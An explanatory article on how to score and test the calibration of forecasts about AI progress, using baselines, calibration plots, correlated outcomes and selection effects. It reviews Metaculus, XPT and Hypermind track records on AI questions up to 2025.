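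Suppose the best AI score on a benchmark is 40 points out of 100 and has been rising by 15 points a year. The crowd forecasts next year's best score with a bell curve centred on 45, with a standard deviation of 6. The actual result is 52, which gives the crowd a CRPS of 4.34 points.

| Baseline | Its forecast | Its CRPS | Crowd's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any score from 0 to 100 equally likely | 8.37 | 0.48 |
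| No change | 40 | 12 | 0.64 |
| Continued trend | 55 | 3 | −0.45 |

The crowd does well against the first two baselines and badly against the third. For a quantity that has been growing steadily, a continued trend is the hardest of the three to beat, and a crowd that can't beat it has added nothing to what extending the trend line would show. The trend forecast here is a single number, but a careful analyst would give it a spread based on its past errors. They would also choose the period used to fit the trend before the result is known, since a different starting year could give a very different line.

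The uniform baseline depends heavily on the range the question writer chose. If a date question runs for 80 years instead of 10, the flat curve spreads its probability over eight times as many years and becomes much easier to beat. A forecaster who gives the right month the same probability in both versions earns about 104 more baseline points on the longer one. The CRPS has a similar problem when analysts rescale every range from 0 to 1, as Metaculus staff did to compare date questions with binary ones. An error of one year then counts as 0.1 on a 10-year range but 0.0125 on an 80-year range.

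For binary questions, 50% is a sensible baseline only if Yes and No were about equally likely. Few bills become law in a given year, so someone who answers 5% to every question about whether a particular bill will pass can easily beat 50%. The base rate for similar bills is a harder baseline to beat. For a milestone with no close precedents, "no change" means a forecast near 0%, which scores very well until the milestone happens. On the log score, where lower is better, the comparison also depends on how close to 0% the analyst sets the baseline. If the milestone happens, a crowd forecast of 0.5% scores 5.3, which is worse than a 1% baseline (4.6) but better than a 0.1% baseline (6.9).

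## Testing calibration with few and related outcomes

An average score shows how large a crowd's errors were, but not their direction. To decide whether to adjust a forecast of 80%, a reader needs to know how often events that the crowd put near 80% have happened. The usual tests are simple, but with a few dozen related AI questions they can easily give the wrong result, whether or not the crowd is biased.

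### Building a calibration table and plot

Analysts can test calibration by taking one forecast per question, made at a fixed time such as a year before the deadline. They sort the forecasts into ranges, called bins, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. The table shows this comparison for a hypothetical crowd that has answered 60 yes-or-no questions. The last column gives the counts that a perfectly calibrated crowd would get at least 90% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

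| Bin | Questions | Average forecast | Expected to happen | Happened | Share that happened | Range for a calibrated crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 22 | 10% | 2.2 | 3 | 14% | 0–5 |
| 25–50% | 10 | 40% | 4.0 | 5 | 50% | 2–7 |
| 50–75% | 8 | 60% | 4.8 | 4 | 50% | 3–7 |
| 75–100% | 20 | 80% | 16.0 | 14 | 70% | 13–19 |

A calibration plot puts the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis, so calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal. Here the two lower bins lie above the diagonal and the two higher bins lie below it. Unlikely events happened more often than the crowd expected and likely events less often, which is typical of overconfidence, but all four counts are well within the range that luck could produce.

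If a perfectly calibrated crowd gives each of 20 events an 80% chance, 16 should happen on average. The standard deviation is √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8, so the count could easily be 14 or 18. Suppose an analyst calls the crowd overconfident only if 12 or fewer events happen. This test would wrongly call a calibrated crowd overconfident about 3% of the time. If events that the crowd puts at 80% happen only 65% of the time, the test would miss the overconfidence in 60% of cases. With 20 questions, the standard deviation of the share of events that happen is 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 400 questions, all with forecasts near 80%.

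The choice of bins is another source of error. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got very different plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative starts with every forecast in its own bin, sorted from lowest to highest. If a bin has a lower share of events than the one before it, the method merges the two, and it repeats this until the share never falls as the forecasts rise. The analyst doesn't choose the bins, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same plot.

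Dimitriadis and colleagues also show how to add a band around the diagonal. A computer simulates the outcomes many times as if every forecast were right, redraws the plot each time, and shades the area that contains, say, 90% of the results. Some points are likely to fall outside a narrow band even if the forecasts are calibrated. For example, on Metaculus's plot of its AI questions, about half of the 50% intervals crossed the diagonal, as they should for a calibrated crowd.

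### Where the answer falls on the forecast curve

For date and numeric questions, analysts look at where the true answer fell on the crowd's curve. In the earlier example, the crowd gave the AI-translated novel a 42% chance of reaching the longlist before January 1, 2031. If the novel reaches it on the last day of 2030, the question gets a value of 0.42, which statisticians call the probability integral transform (PIT) value. If the crowd is calibrated, these values should be spread evenly from 0 to 1, because one event in ten should happen before the date by which the crowd gave it a 10% chance of happening, and so on for other percentages.

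*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes the shapes that common errors produce in a bar chart of these values. The table shows how those shapes might look for 40 date questions that have all settled.

| Crowd | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10 | Flat |
| Overconfident, with curves too narrow | 16 | 5 | 4 | 15 | U |
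| Underconfident, with curves too wide | 3 | 16 | 17 | 4 | Hump |
| Expected events too late | 20 | 11 | 6 | 3 | Triangle |
| Expected events too early | 3 | 6 | 11 | 20 | Triangle |

The direction of the triangle depends on the type of question. A crowd that underestimates AI progress will expect milestones too late and benchmark scores too low, so its values will cluster near 0 for date questions and near 1 for score questions. If an analyst puts both types in one chart without reversing one of them, the chart will be U-shaped, and the crowd will look overconfident even though it consistently underestimated progress.

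Counting how often outcomes fall outside an interval has a similar weakness, because the count doesn't show whether the interval was too narrow or in the wrong place. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 AI models to forecast the course of simulated strategy games. The models' 90% intervals contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes, which suggests that they were overconfident. But 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when the rate should have been at most 25%. Many forecasts at that distance were therefore too low, and widening them without raising them would have only partly fixed the problem.

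An even spread doesn't prove that forecasts are good. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, a forecaster who ignored all current information and drew the same curve 10,000 times passed the test, even though the middle half of that curve was about 40% wider than an ideal forecaster's. Opposite biases can also cancel out, so a crowd that expects chips too early and new laws too late could produce an almost flat chart.

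With 40 questions, each quarter should contain 10 values, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. A cumulative plot suits small samples better than a bar chart. The analyst sorts the values and plots the share that lies at or below each one, and the plot should again follow the diagonal. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives a simple way to add a band showing how far the plot could stray by chance, which is to draw the same number of random values between 0 and 1 many times and plot each set. Questions about small whole numbers, such as how many AI bills a legislature will pass, need a further adjustment, because even perfect forecasts give unevenly spread values. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes one that picks a random point within the step that the forecast's cumulative curve takes at the actual number.

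### One advance that settles many questions

The bands and ranges above assume that outcomes are independent, but a new training method could raise scores in mathematics, coding and science within a few months and settle a dozen questions at once.

Suppose 20 questions depend partly on whether such a method works, and the chance that it does is 50%. If it works, each of the 20 events has a 95% chance of happening. If it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. A crowd that knows these probabilities should answer 80% to every question. On average 16 events will happen, but the actual number will usually be close to 19 or close to 13. Its standard deviation is 3.4 events, almost double the 1.8 for independent outcomes. The crowd will look underconfident if about 19 events happen and overconfident if about 13 do, although its forecasts were as good as anyone's could have been.

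A formula from survey research shows how much information such a set contains. If *n* questions have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For *n* outcomes that each have variance σ², the average has a variance of σ²/*n* if they are independent, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. In the example of the training method, ρ is 0.14, so the 20 questions are worth between five and six.

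For 64 questions with an average correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 64/7.3, or about 9 independent questions. If all 64 forecasts were 80%, the standard deviation of the observed share would rise from 5 to 13.5 percentage points. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because at this correlation even a million of them are equivalent to no more than 10 independent ones.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

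- All outcomes have the same variance. This isn't true of most sets, since the outcome of a question at 50% varies much more than the outcome of one at 5%.
- Every question counts equally.
- ρ is the average over all pairs of questions, including those with nothing in common. It measures whether outcomes tend to miss their forecasts in the same direction.
- Only the spread of the average matters. The formula doesn't show that the results in the example cluster around two values.

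The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed the original formula intuitively. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) later derived it from a statistical model in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* and found that it errs on the cautious side. Lynn and Gabler warn that the usual approximation can be poor if a survey weights its responses or draws groups of different sizes. Sets of AI questions often have groups of different sizes, with many questions on one popular benchmark and single questions on other subjects.

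For AI questions, the biggest uncertainty is the value of ρ. There has been only one sequence of AI advances, so nobody can observe how the same questions would have turned out in others. An analyst can try several values of ρ and treat a conclusion as weak if it holds only when ρ is 0. With a ρ of 0.05, 64 questions carry about as much information as 15 independent ones, and with a ρ of 0.2, about as much as 5.

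Outcomes can also be negatively correlated, which may make forecasters look better calibrated than they should. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance will be perfectly calibrated whoever wins. One who gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, will look miscalibrated because 20% of them succeeded, even though this forecast is more useful. The same applies to a set of questions on which company will have the top model next June.

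Comparing two forecasters on the same questions is usually easier than measuring the calibration of one, because a surprise tends to worsen both their scores. *ForecastBench* (2024) compares AI systems question by question for this reason. Its significance tests still treat the questions as independent, and the paper acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in the results.

Better evidence has to come from other periods. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods and varying both the forecast dates and the outcome dates. Otherwise a single event, such as a presidential election or the training method above, can affect the results in every period.

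### Why settled date questions mislead

Suppose that in January 2027 a crowd forecasts the dates of 20 AI milestones, and each forecast curve gives a 15% chance that the milestone will happen before January 2029. By then three have happened, which is the number expected from the curves, and all three came long before their median dates. To someone who looks only at the settled questions, the crowd's dates appear much too late, because three out of three milestones arrived early. If these three were a random sample of the 20, the chance that all of them would fall in the first 15% of their curves would be 0.3%.

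The three milestones that happened aren't a random sample. Any milestone that happened by January 2029 had to fall in the first 15% of its forecast curve, however good the forecast was. The correct comparison includes the 17 questions still open. The forecasts gave each of the 20 milestones a 15% chance of happening by that date, so the expected number was three, which is how many happened.

| What the analyst counts | Questions | Crowd's forecast | Result |
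|---|---|---|---|
| Settled questions that came before their medians | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| All events before January 2029 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

The same method works when the probabilities differ. The analyst picks a forecast date and a later cut-off date, then reads from each curve the probability that the event would happen by the cut-off. The analyst adds up these probabilities and compares the total with the number of events that happened by then. The curves must be the ones from the forecast date, since forecasters will have updated theirs as the cut-off approached.

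Even the correct comparison is a weak test here. With an expected count of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.6, a calibrated crowd has about a 2% chance of seeing seven or more events, so seven would be fairly good evidence that the crowd was too slow. Evidence that it was too fast is harder to get, because a calibrated crowd would see even the lowest possible count, zero, 4% of the time.

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, explain that researchers can't leave these patients out, because they may be a large share of the data and their survival so far is itself evidence. In their version of the even-spread test, a patient who is still alive counts as a fraction in each part of the curve that lies ahead. Applying this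 method to the 17 open milestones spreads them evenly from 0.15 to 1. The three that happened lie below 0.15, so the chart is perfectly flat. However, most of that flatness comes from assuming that the open milestones are evenly spread, and the crowd's forecasts for 2029 and later remain untested.

Yes-or-no questions with distant deadlines can mislead in the same way. A question on whether something will happen before 2035 can resolve Yes in any year, but it normally can't resolve No until 2035. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. Until the last deadline had passed, the settled events had happened more often than even this forecaster predicted.

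Lehmann then looked at 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved early, with deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. The effect may be larger for AI questions, because so many have deadlines years away.

Researchers can correct for this bias by leaving out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias, according to Lehmann, but not every researcher does. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set for AI forecasters, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early. A system with information about how the researchers selected the questions could work out the answers without forecasting.

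Leaving questions out also reduces the amount of data, and the questions with the longest horizons are added last. Lehmann therefore prefers forecasts that give a probability for each year. An analyst can test the probabilities for the years that have passed without waiting for the final deadline.

### Questions that drop out or count twice

A track record also depends on which questions people choose to write. Users tend to ask about whatever seems interesting and uncertain at the time, and good calibration on those questions may not carry over to others. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a stronger bias, because newspapers more often report events that happened than events that didn't.

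Annulled and unresolved questions can distort the record further. Suppose 100 benchmark questions each have a forecast of 40%, and 40 of the events happen. Moderators annul 15 of the other 60 questions because developers have stopped using the benchmarks. The recorded rate is then 40 out of 85, or 47%, and a calibrated crowd looks too pessimistic about AI progress. If instead 15 of the 40 successes remain unresolved because of disputes, the rate is 25 out of 85, or 29%, and the crowd looks too optimistic. An analyst can check how much the missing questions matter by counting them all as Yes and then all as No. In the first example, this gives a range of 40% to 55%.

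Haider and colleagues make the standard assumption that when a patient leaves a study is unrelated to when the patient dies. The equivalent assumption for AI questions, that annulment is unrelated to the answer, often fails. A question may be annulled because developers have abandoned the benchmark it depends on, and they may do that because their models have almost reached the maximum score or because the models have made so little progress that nobody wants to publish the results.

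Overlapping questions give one event too much weight. If one question asks whether a model will score 90% on a test by the end of 2027, another asks the same about 2028 and a second platform copies both, a model that reaches 90% in 2027 settles all four. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that duplicating an event increases its share of a forecaster's total score, and suggests giving each block of related questions the same weight. Counting individual forecasts inflates the sample far more. Lehmann's Metaculus data contain 435,259 forecasts on only 2,018 events.

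### A checklist for published calibration claims

- Find the number of separate events behind the claim, not the number of forecasts. Treat questions that one announcement could settle as a group.
- Find out how long before the outcome the forecasts stood.
- Check that the deadline of every yes-or-no question had passed when the analyst collected the data. For date questions, look for a comparison that includes the open ones.
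- Look for the number of annulled and overdue questions, and see whether the result would survive if they had all gone the other way.
- Look for bands or intervals on the plot. If they assume independence, work out the effective number of questions with a correlation of 0.1 and widen them accordingly. Going from 64 questions to 9 makes them about 2.7 times as wide.
- See whether the pattern depends on one bin or on where the analyst drew the boundaries.
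- If the claim is that a crowd was overconfident, check whether the misses fell on both sides. If date and numeric questions share a chart, check that the analyst reversed one type so that faster progress points the same way in both.
- Look for a score against a sensible baseline as well, since good calibration alone isn't enough.

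## The record of Metaculus AI questions up to 2023

Between July 2021 and July 2023, four analyses tested how well Metaculus users had forecast AI. Charles Dillon checked whether their forecasts were biased towards faster or slower progress. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, compared the crowd's forecasts with a simple base rate. A month earlier, Grilo had called the crowd's AI forecasts close to random, and Metaculus (2023) responded with an analysis by its staff members Mühlbacher and Scoblic. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined a contest commissioned by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

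Nearly all the outcomes date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or the few months after it, so the results mainly describe that earlier period. The four analyses also scored different forecasts, taken at different times.

| Analysis | Published | Settled questions | Forecast scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon | July 2021 | 41 yes-or-no, 16 numeric, 7 date | Community prediction, a quarter of the way from opening to closing |
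| Grilo | March and April 2023 | About 46 yes-or-no in one AI category, then 64 in all of them | Both of Metaculus's aggregates, averaged over the time each question was open |
| Mühlbacher and Scoblic | May 2023 | 64 yes-or-no, 88 numeric or date | Both aggregates, averaged over the time each question was open |
| Prieto | July 2023 | 69 numeric | Metaculus prediction when the question closed |

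### Fewer events than forecasters expected

Dillon's 41 yes-or-no questions were about whether some development would happen by a given date. The forecasts added up to 17.5 expected events, and 11 happened. How strongly this suggests that forecasters expected too much too soon depends on how correlated the outcomes were. If the forecasts were calibrated and the outcomes independent, the chance of 11 or fewer events would be only 2.5%. With an average correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes, it would be about 18%. Dillon also tried a more cautious forecast, using the 25th percentile of the forecasters on each question instead of the median. That version implied 13.7 events, which would make the chance of 11 or fewer 25%.

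The Brier score of 0.203 didn't reveal a bias, because it was almost exactly what a calibrated crowd should expect from those forecasts. When an event fails to happen, the score on that question is better than expected if the forecast was 30% and worse if it was 70%, and here the two effects roughly cancelled out. The score also doesn't show much ability to pick out the likely developments. Someone who had known in advance that 27% of the events would happen, and had answered 27% every time, would have scored slightly better, at 0.196.

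On the 16 numeric questions, progress was faster than the forecast eight times and slower eight times, but the errors were much larger than the forecasts implied. Only two results fell in the middle half of the forecast distribution, where about eight would be expected. If the crowd were calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be 0.2%. Both results were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year. The other outcomes often depended on more factors. For example, the number of supercomputers that exceed a certain speed on a benchmark depends on the machines and on whether their owners still run the benchmark. One result landed far outside the forecast because demand from cryptocurrency miners pushed up the price of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work.

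For six of the seven date questions that had resolved, the event came earlier than the median forecast. This is the selection effect described in the previous section, and Dillon corrected for it by using all 41 date questions on the site.

| Forecast chance of resolving by mid-2021 | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

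Adding up the lower and upper ends of these ranges gives between 6 and 16 expected events. Seven occurred, so the crowd may have been about right or may have expected more than twice as many.

In Dillon's view, all this was weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon. The yes-or-no forecasts had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days, so they provide little evidence about longer-range forecasts. Dillon also decided by hand which answers counted as faster progress, and treated anything that seemed worse for AI safety as faster.

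### The dispute over "close to random"

In March 2023, Metaculus's track record page showed an average Brier score of 0.126 for the community prediction across all subjects, but 0.237 for the category "Artificial intelligence". Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, so Grilo described the AI forecasts as close to random.

Metaculus correctly objected that this category held only some of its AI questions, but by then Grilo had already widened the sample. Grilo's April follow-up covered all the AI categories and gave the community prediction a score of 0.210 on 64 questions. Metaculus's analysis in May, by Mühlbacher and Scoblic, gave it 0.207, also on 64 questions. The two sides therefore nearly agreed on the score but disagreed about how good it was. Their scores for the Metaculus prediction differed more, at 0.160 in the April follow-up and 0.182 in Metaculus's analysis, but in both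 it beat the community prediction.

A score of 0.207 removes 17% of the error of always answering 50%, whereas 0.237 removes only 5%. A harder baseline would use the base rate. For each question, Grilo looked at how earlier questions in the same categories had resolved and forecast

(1 + number that resolved Yes) / (2 + number that resolved)

Laplace's rule of succession forecasts a question from the share of earlier questions that resolved Yes, after adding one to the Yes count and two to the total. If 4 of 10 earlier questions had resolved Yes, the forecast would be 5/12, or 42%. On AI questions the rule had a Brier score of 0.248, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The community prediction's score was about 15% lower than the rule's. In one series of only seven AI questions, however, the community prediction scored 0.203 and the rule scored 0.144.

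The same rule scored 0.247 on questions about all subjects, where the community prediction removed about 49% of the error. AI questions were therefore no harder than others for someone who knew only the base rate. Either less useful information was available about AI, or the crowd made worse use of what there was. Metaculus suspected that the AI questions were harder, which is plausible but can't be checked from these scores.

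Mühlbacher and Scoblic made two arguments that a score of 0.207 is far from chance. They argued first, correctly, that even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would expect a worse score on events with a true probability between 30% and 70%.

Their other argument is based on a simulation. They assumed that each of the 64 questions would resolve Yes with a probability equal to its average community prediction, which made the simulated crowd perfectly calibrated. They then drew random outcomes many times and scored the crowd on each set. It scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. They concluded that the data could not rule out perfect calibration, and so could not show that the crowd was near chance.

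That conclusion doesn't follow, because a crowd that always answers 50% can also be perfectly calibrated. The useful test is whether the crowd's Brier score of 0.207 is better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%, by more than luck would explain. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is a reasonable guess, the average over 64 independent questions has a standard error of 0.025. The crowd's lead is then about 1.7 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of some skill. Correlation between the questions would probably weaken that evidence.

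Metaculus had become more careful about this by 2024, when Tom_Metaculus's *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* warned that treating related questions as independent can overstate statistical significance, and proposed giving them less weight. The essay also noted that an analyst who already knows the results can usually find a scoring method that supports the preferred conclusion, and recommended choosing the method beforehand. In 2023, both sides had instead chosen their categories and baselines after the outcomes were public.

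Metaculus also had a conflict of interest, which one reader mentioned when asking for the data and code so that others could reproduce the work. The reader was told that the data were available through the site's public data interface, and that the code could be shared on request because it was mixed in with a larger project. The 0.207 is close to the April figure, which is some reassurance, but nobody outside Metaculus seems to have repeated the simulation.

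The reply had stronger evidence from its 88 numeric and date questions. The community prediction had an average error (CRPS) of 0.096, 44% lower than the 0.172 for a flat forecast across each question's range. When Mühlbacher and Scoblic resampled the questions, the crowd did as badly as the flat forecast less than 0.1% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even if the questions were somewhat correlated. But a flat forecast is easy to beat, and they didn't compare the crowd with forecasts that assumed a continued trend or no change.

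### Benchmarks, chips and paper counts

Open Philanthropy commissioned its tournament from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for the forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. These had closed between four months and two years before the outcome. Prieto took the forecast at each question's close and found where the result fell on the forecast curve. Prieto reversed the scale for measures where a lower number means a better model.

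Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no bias, because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. A calibrated crowd would average about the 50th percentile in every row of the table.

| Category | Questions | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | 32 | 63rd |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | 10 | 37th |
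| Computing power and its price | 10 | 24th |
| Number of papers published | 17 | 23rd |

Benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and paper counts were lower. Economic results were also lower, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Prieto suggested that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but gave several reasons to doubt this interpretation.

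The compute questions are the weakest support for that reading. Most of them concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest had no GPUs. The two largest misses were about how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. The median forecast for January 2022 was 69 points per dollar, but the result was 23 because supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven up prices. Forecasts were better on the questions closest to AI. The crowd's median for the largest AI training run by February 2023 was about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days (a petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day). The result was about 32,000, well below the median but within the middle half of the forecast.

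Forecasts of paper counts erred more consistently, with 15 of the 17 results falling below the median forecast. Forecasters seem to have assumed that recent exponential growth would continue. They expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, but researchers posted about 8,100. Over shorter periods, though, the number of papers may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

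The benchmark result needs the most careful interpretation, because people cite it as evidence that forecasters underestimate AI. The 32 questions covered only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates, so the questions are far from independent. The bias also changes with the date.

| Date of the result | Benchmark questions | Average percentile of the result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 11 | 77th |
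| January 2022 | 10 | 65th |
| February 2023 | 11 | 47th |

By February 2023 there was no underestimate on average. SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, shows how this could happen. After one small improvement, the best score was 90.94% on all three dates, while the median forecasts, made in early 2021, were 90.74%, 91.05% and 91.85%. The same score was at the 88th percentile of the first forecast and the 11th percentile of the last, so progress was faster than the crowd expected at the first date but slower by the last.

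On questions a few months ahead, forecasters often assumed that almost nothing would change. For COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the middle half of the June 2021 forecast ran from 57.3 to 57.6 points, close to the existing record. A new paper came out about a month after the question closed, and the result was 58.7. The miss was small, but the forecast was so narrow that it scored terribly. On questions two years ahead, forecasters allowed for more improvement, but on some benchmarks there was none. The median forecast was that the record on *Montezuma's Revenge* would rise more than thirtyfold, but it didn't change, possibly because researchers had stopped trying to improve it.

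The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric and date questions on Metaculus. These scores use base-2 logarithms and measure the improvement over a flat forecast, so higher is better. A score of 0.701 means the forecast typically gave the actual result about 1.6 times as much probability as a flat forecast would have, and 2.17 means about 4.5 times. The forecast beat the flat forecast on about 70% of the questions.

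A Metaculus staff member commented under *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that the comparison with the rest of the site was a bit unfair. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, so the last forecasts were made much further ahead. Prieto accepted this as an important caveat. The staff member added that 70% isn't as poor as it sounds. Even a perfect forecast for the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because the other third of rolls produce the less likely sums.

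The average also depends heavily on a few questions. It would have been 0.93 without the two on GPU prices, and 0.54 without the two on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The latter two scored very high largely because the result was at the bottom of the allowed range.

Prieto found no sign that scores were worse on questions with longer horizons or better on those with more forecasters. The prize money doesn't seem to have helped much either. An earlier Metaculus series, whose forecasters were a mix of top users and AI safety experts, had an average score of 1.766 on its 11 resolved numeric questions and showed no bias. The difference might be due to better forecasters or easier questions.

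### How a crowd can be too fast and too slow at once

Forecasters expected faster progress than occurred on Dillon's yes-or-no questions and slower progress than occurred on the tournament's benchmark questions. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because forecasters also expected more than happened in the tournament's other three categories, and because some of Dillon's questions depended on whether anyone attempted the task as well as on technical progress.

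The same crowd can even make both errors about a single benchmark. Suppose the best score is 80 today.

| Best score a year from now | Crowd's forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| Still 80 | 60% | 20% |
| 81 to 89 | 25% | 75% |
| 90 or more | 15% | 5% |

A crowd can underrate ordinary improvement and overrate breakthroughs. For example, its median on a numeric question might be 80 when the result will probably be higher, which suggests it expects progress to be too slow. On a yes-or-no question about reaching 90, the same crowd might give a probability of 15% when the true chance is 5%, which suggests it expects progress to be too fast. One of the *Montezuma's Revenge* forecasts had roughly this pattern, with one peak near the existing record and another near the top of the range. Dillon's questions don't have enough detailed forecasts to show how common the pattern was.

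Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but expected them to have learned from this already. Metaculus then opened a question on whether the underestimate would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that forecasters in the 2022 XPT also gave too little probability to the scores language models later achieved.

### What the four analyses have in common

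On yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored between 0.203 and 0.210 in all three analyses, one of which covered 41 questions and the others 64 each. These scores are modestly better than answering 50% every time. The three analyses must share many questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were different. On numeric questions, crowds did clearly better than a flat guess, but their curves were often too narrow. Dillon found this directly, and Metaculus's staff saw it in the worst numeric forecasts. Where the analysts compared AI questions with the rest of the site, forecasts on the AI questions were worse.

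Widening numeric forecasts, especially those bunched around the current record, is more defensible than shifting every AI forecast in one direction. None of the four justifies such a shift, so it would be a mistake to add a year to every date because of Dillon's 11 events or to raise every benchmark forecast because of the tournament.

More recent scores from Metaculus don't show whether its AI forecasts have improved. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the community prediction a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 yes-or-no questions, but these cover all subjects. Metaculus has put more work into measuring how well AI systems forecast, and *AI forecasting in 2026* collects ten of its analyses on that subject. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on when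 AGI will arrive. Most of the record up to 2023 consists of short-term questions. Some of the most precise, about benchmark scores a few months away, had the narrowest forecasts and some of the worst misses.

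## The record on AI outcomes from 2022 to 2026

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a French company that runs forecasting contests. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, tested language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. MATH contains problems from school mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

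| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 30, 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. The crowd did not expect the best MATH score to pass 50% until 2025, so AI was about three years ahead of the forecast.

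The choice of date made this miss look worse. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model whose developers published the result on June 30, the day of the deadline. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

Low pay and a restriction on the website may also help explain the Hypermind forecasters' errors. Between 60 and 70 people shared $5,000 for each benchmark, or roughly $20 per person for each year's forecast, and the website limited how wide a forecast curve could be. But neither problem affected Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

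Some crowds learned from the surprise. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared forecasts for June 2023 that he and Metaculus users had made in July 2022, soon after Minerva. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. The Metaculus forecasts were very similar and slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month but again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. At one point their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the methods of two existing models would already give 74.2%. So they had underrated what was already possible, as well as failing to foresee new inventions.

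### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

The XPT's superforecasters and experts forecast the same two benchmarks for 2024 in two stages. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score would be below 55%. They had not accounted for Minerva, which was released around that time. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

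By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 XPT questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions. For the three benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one.

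| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

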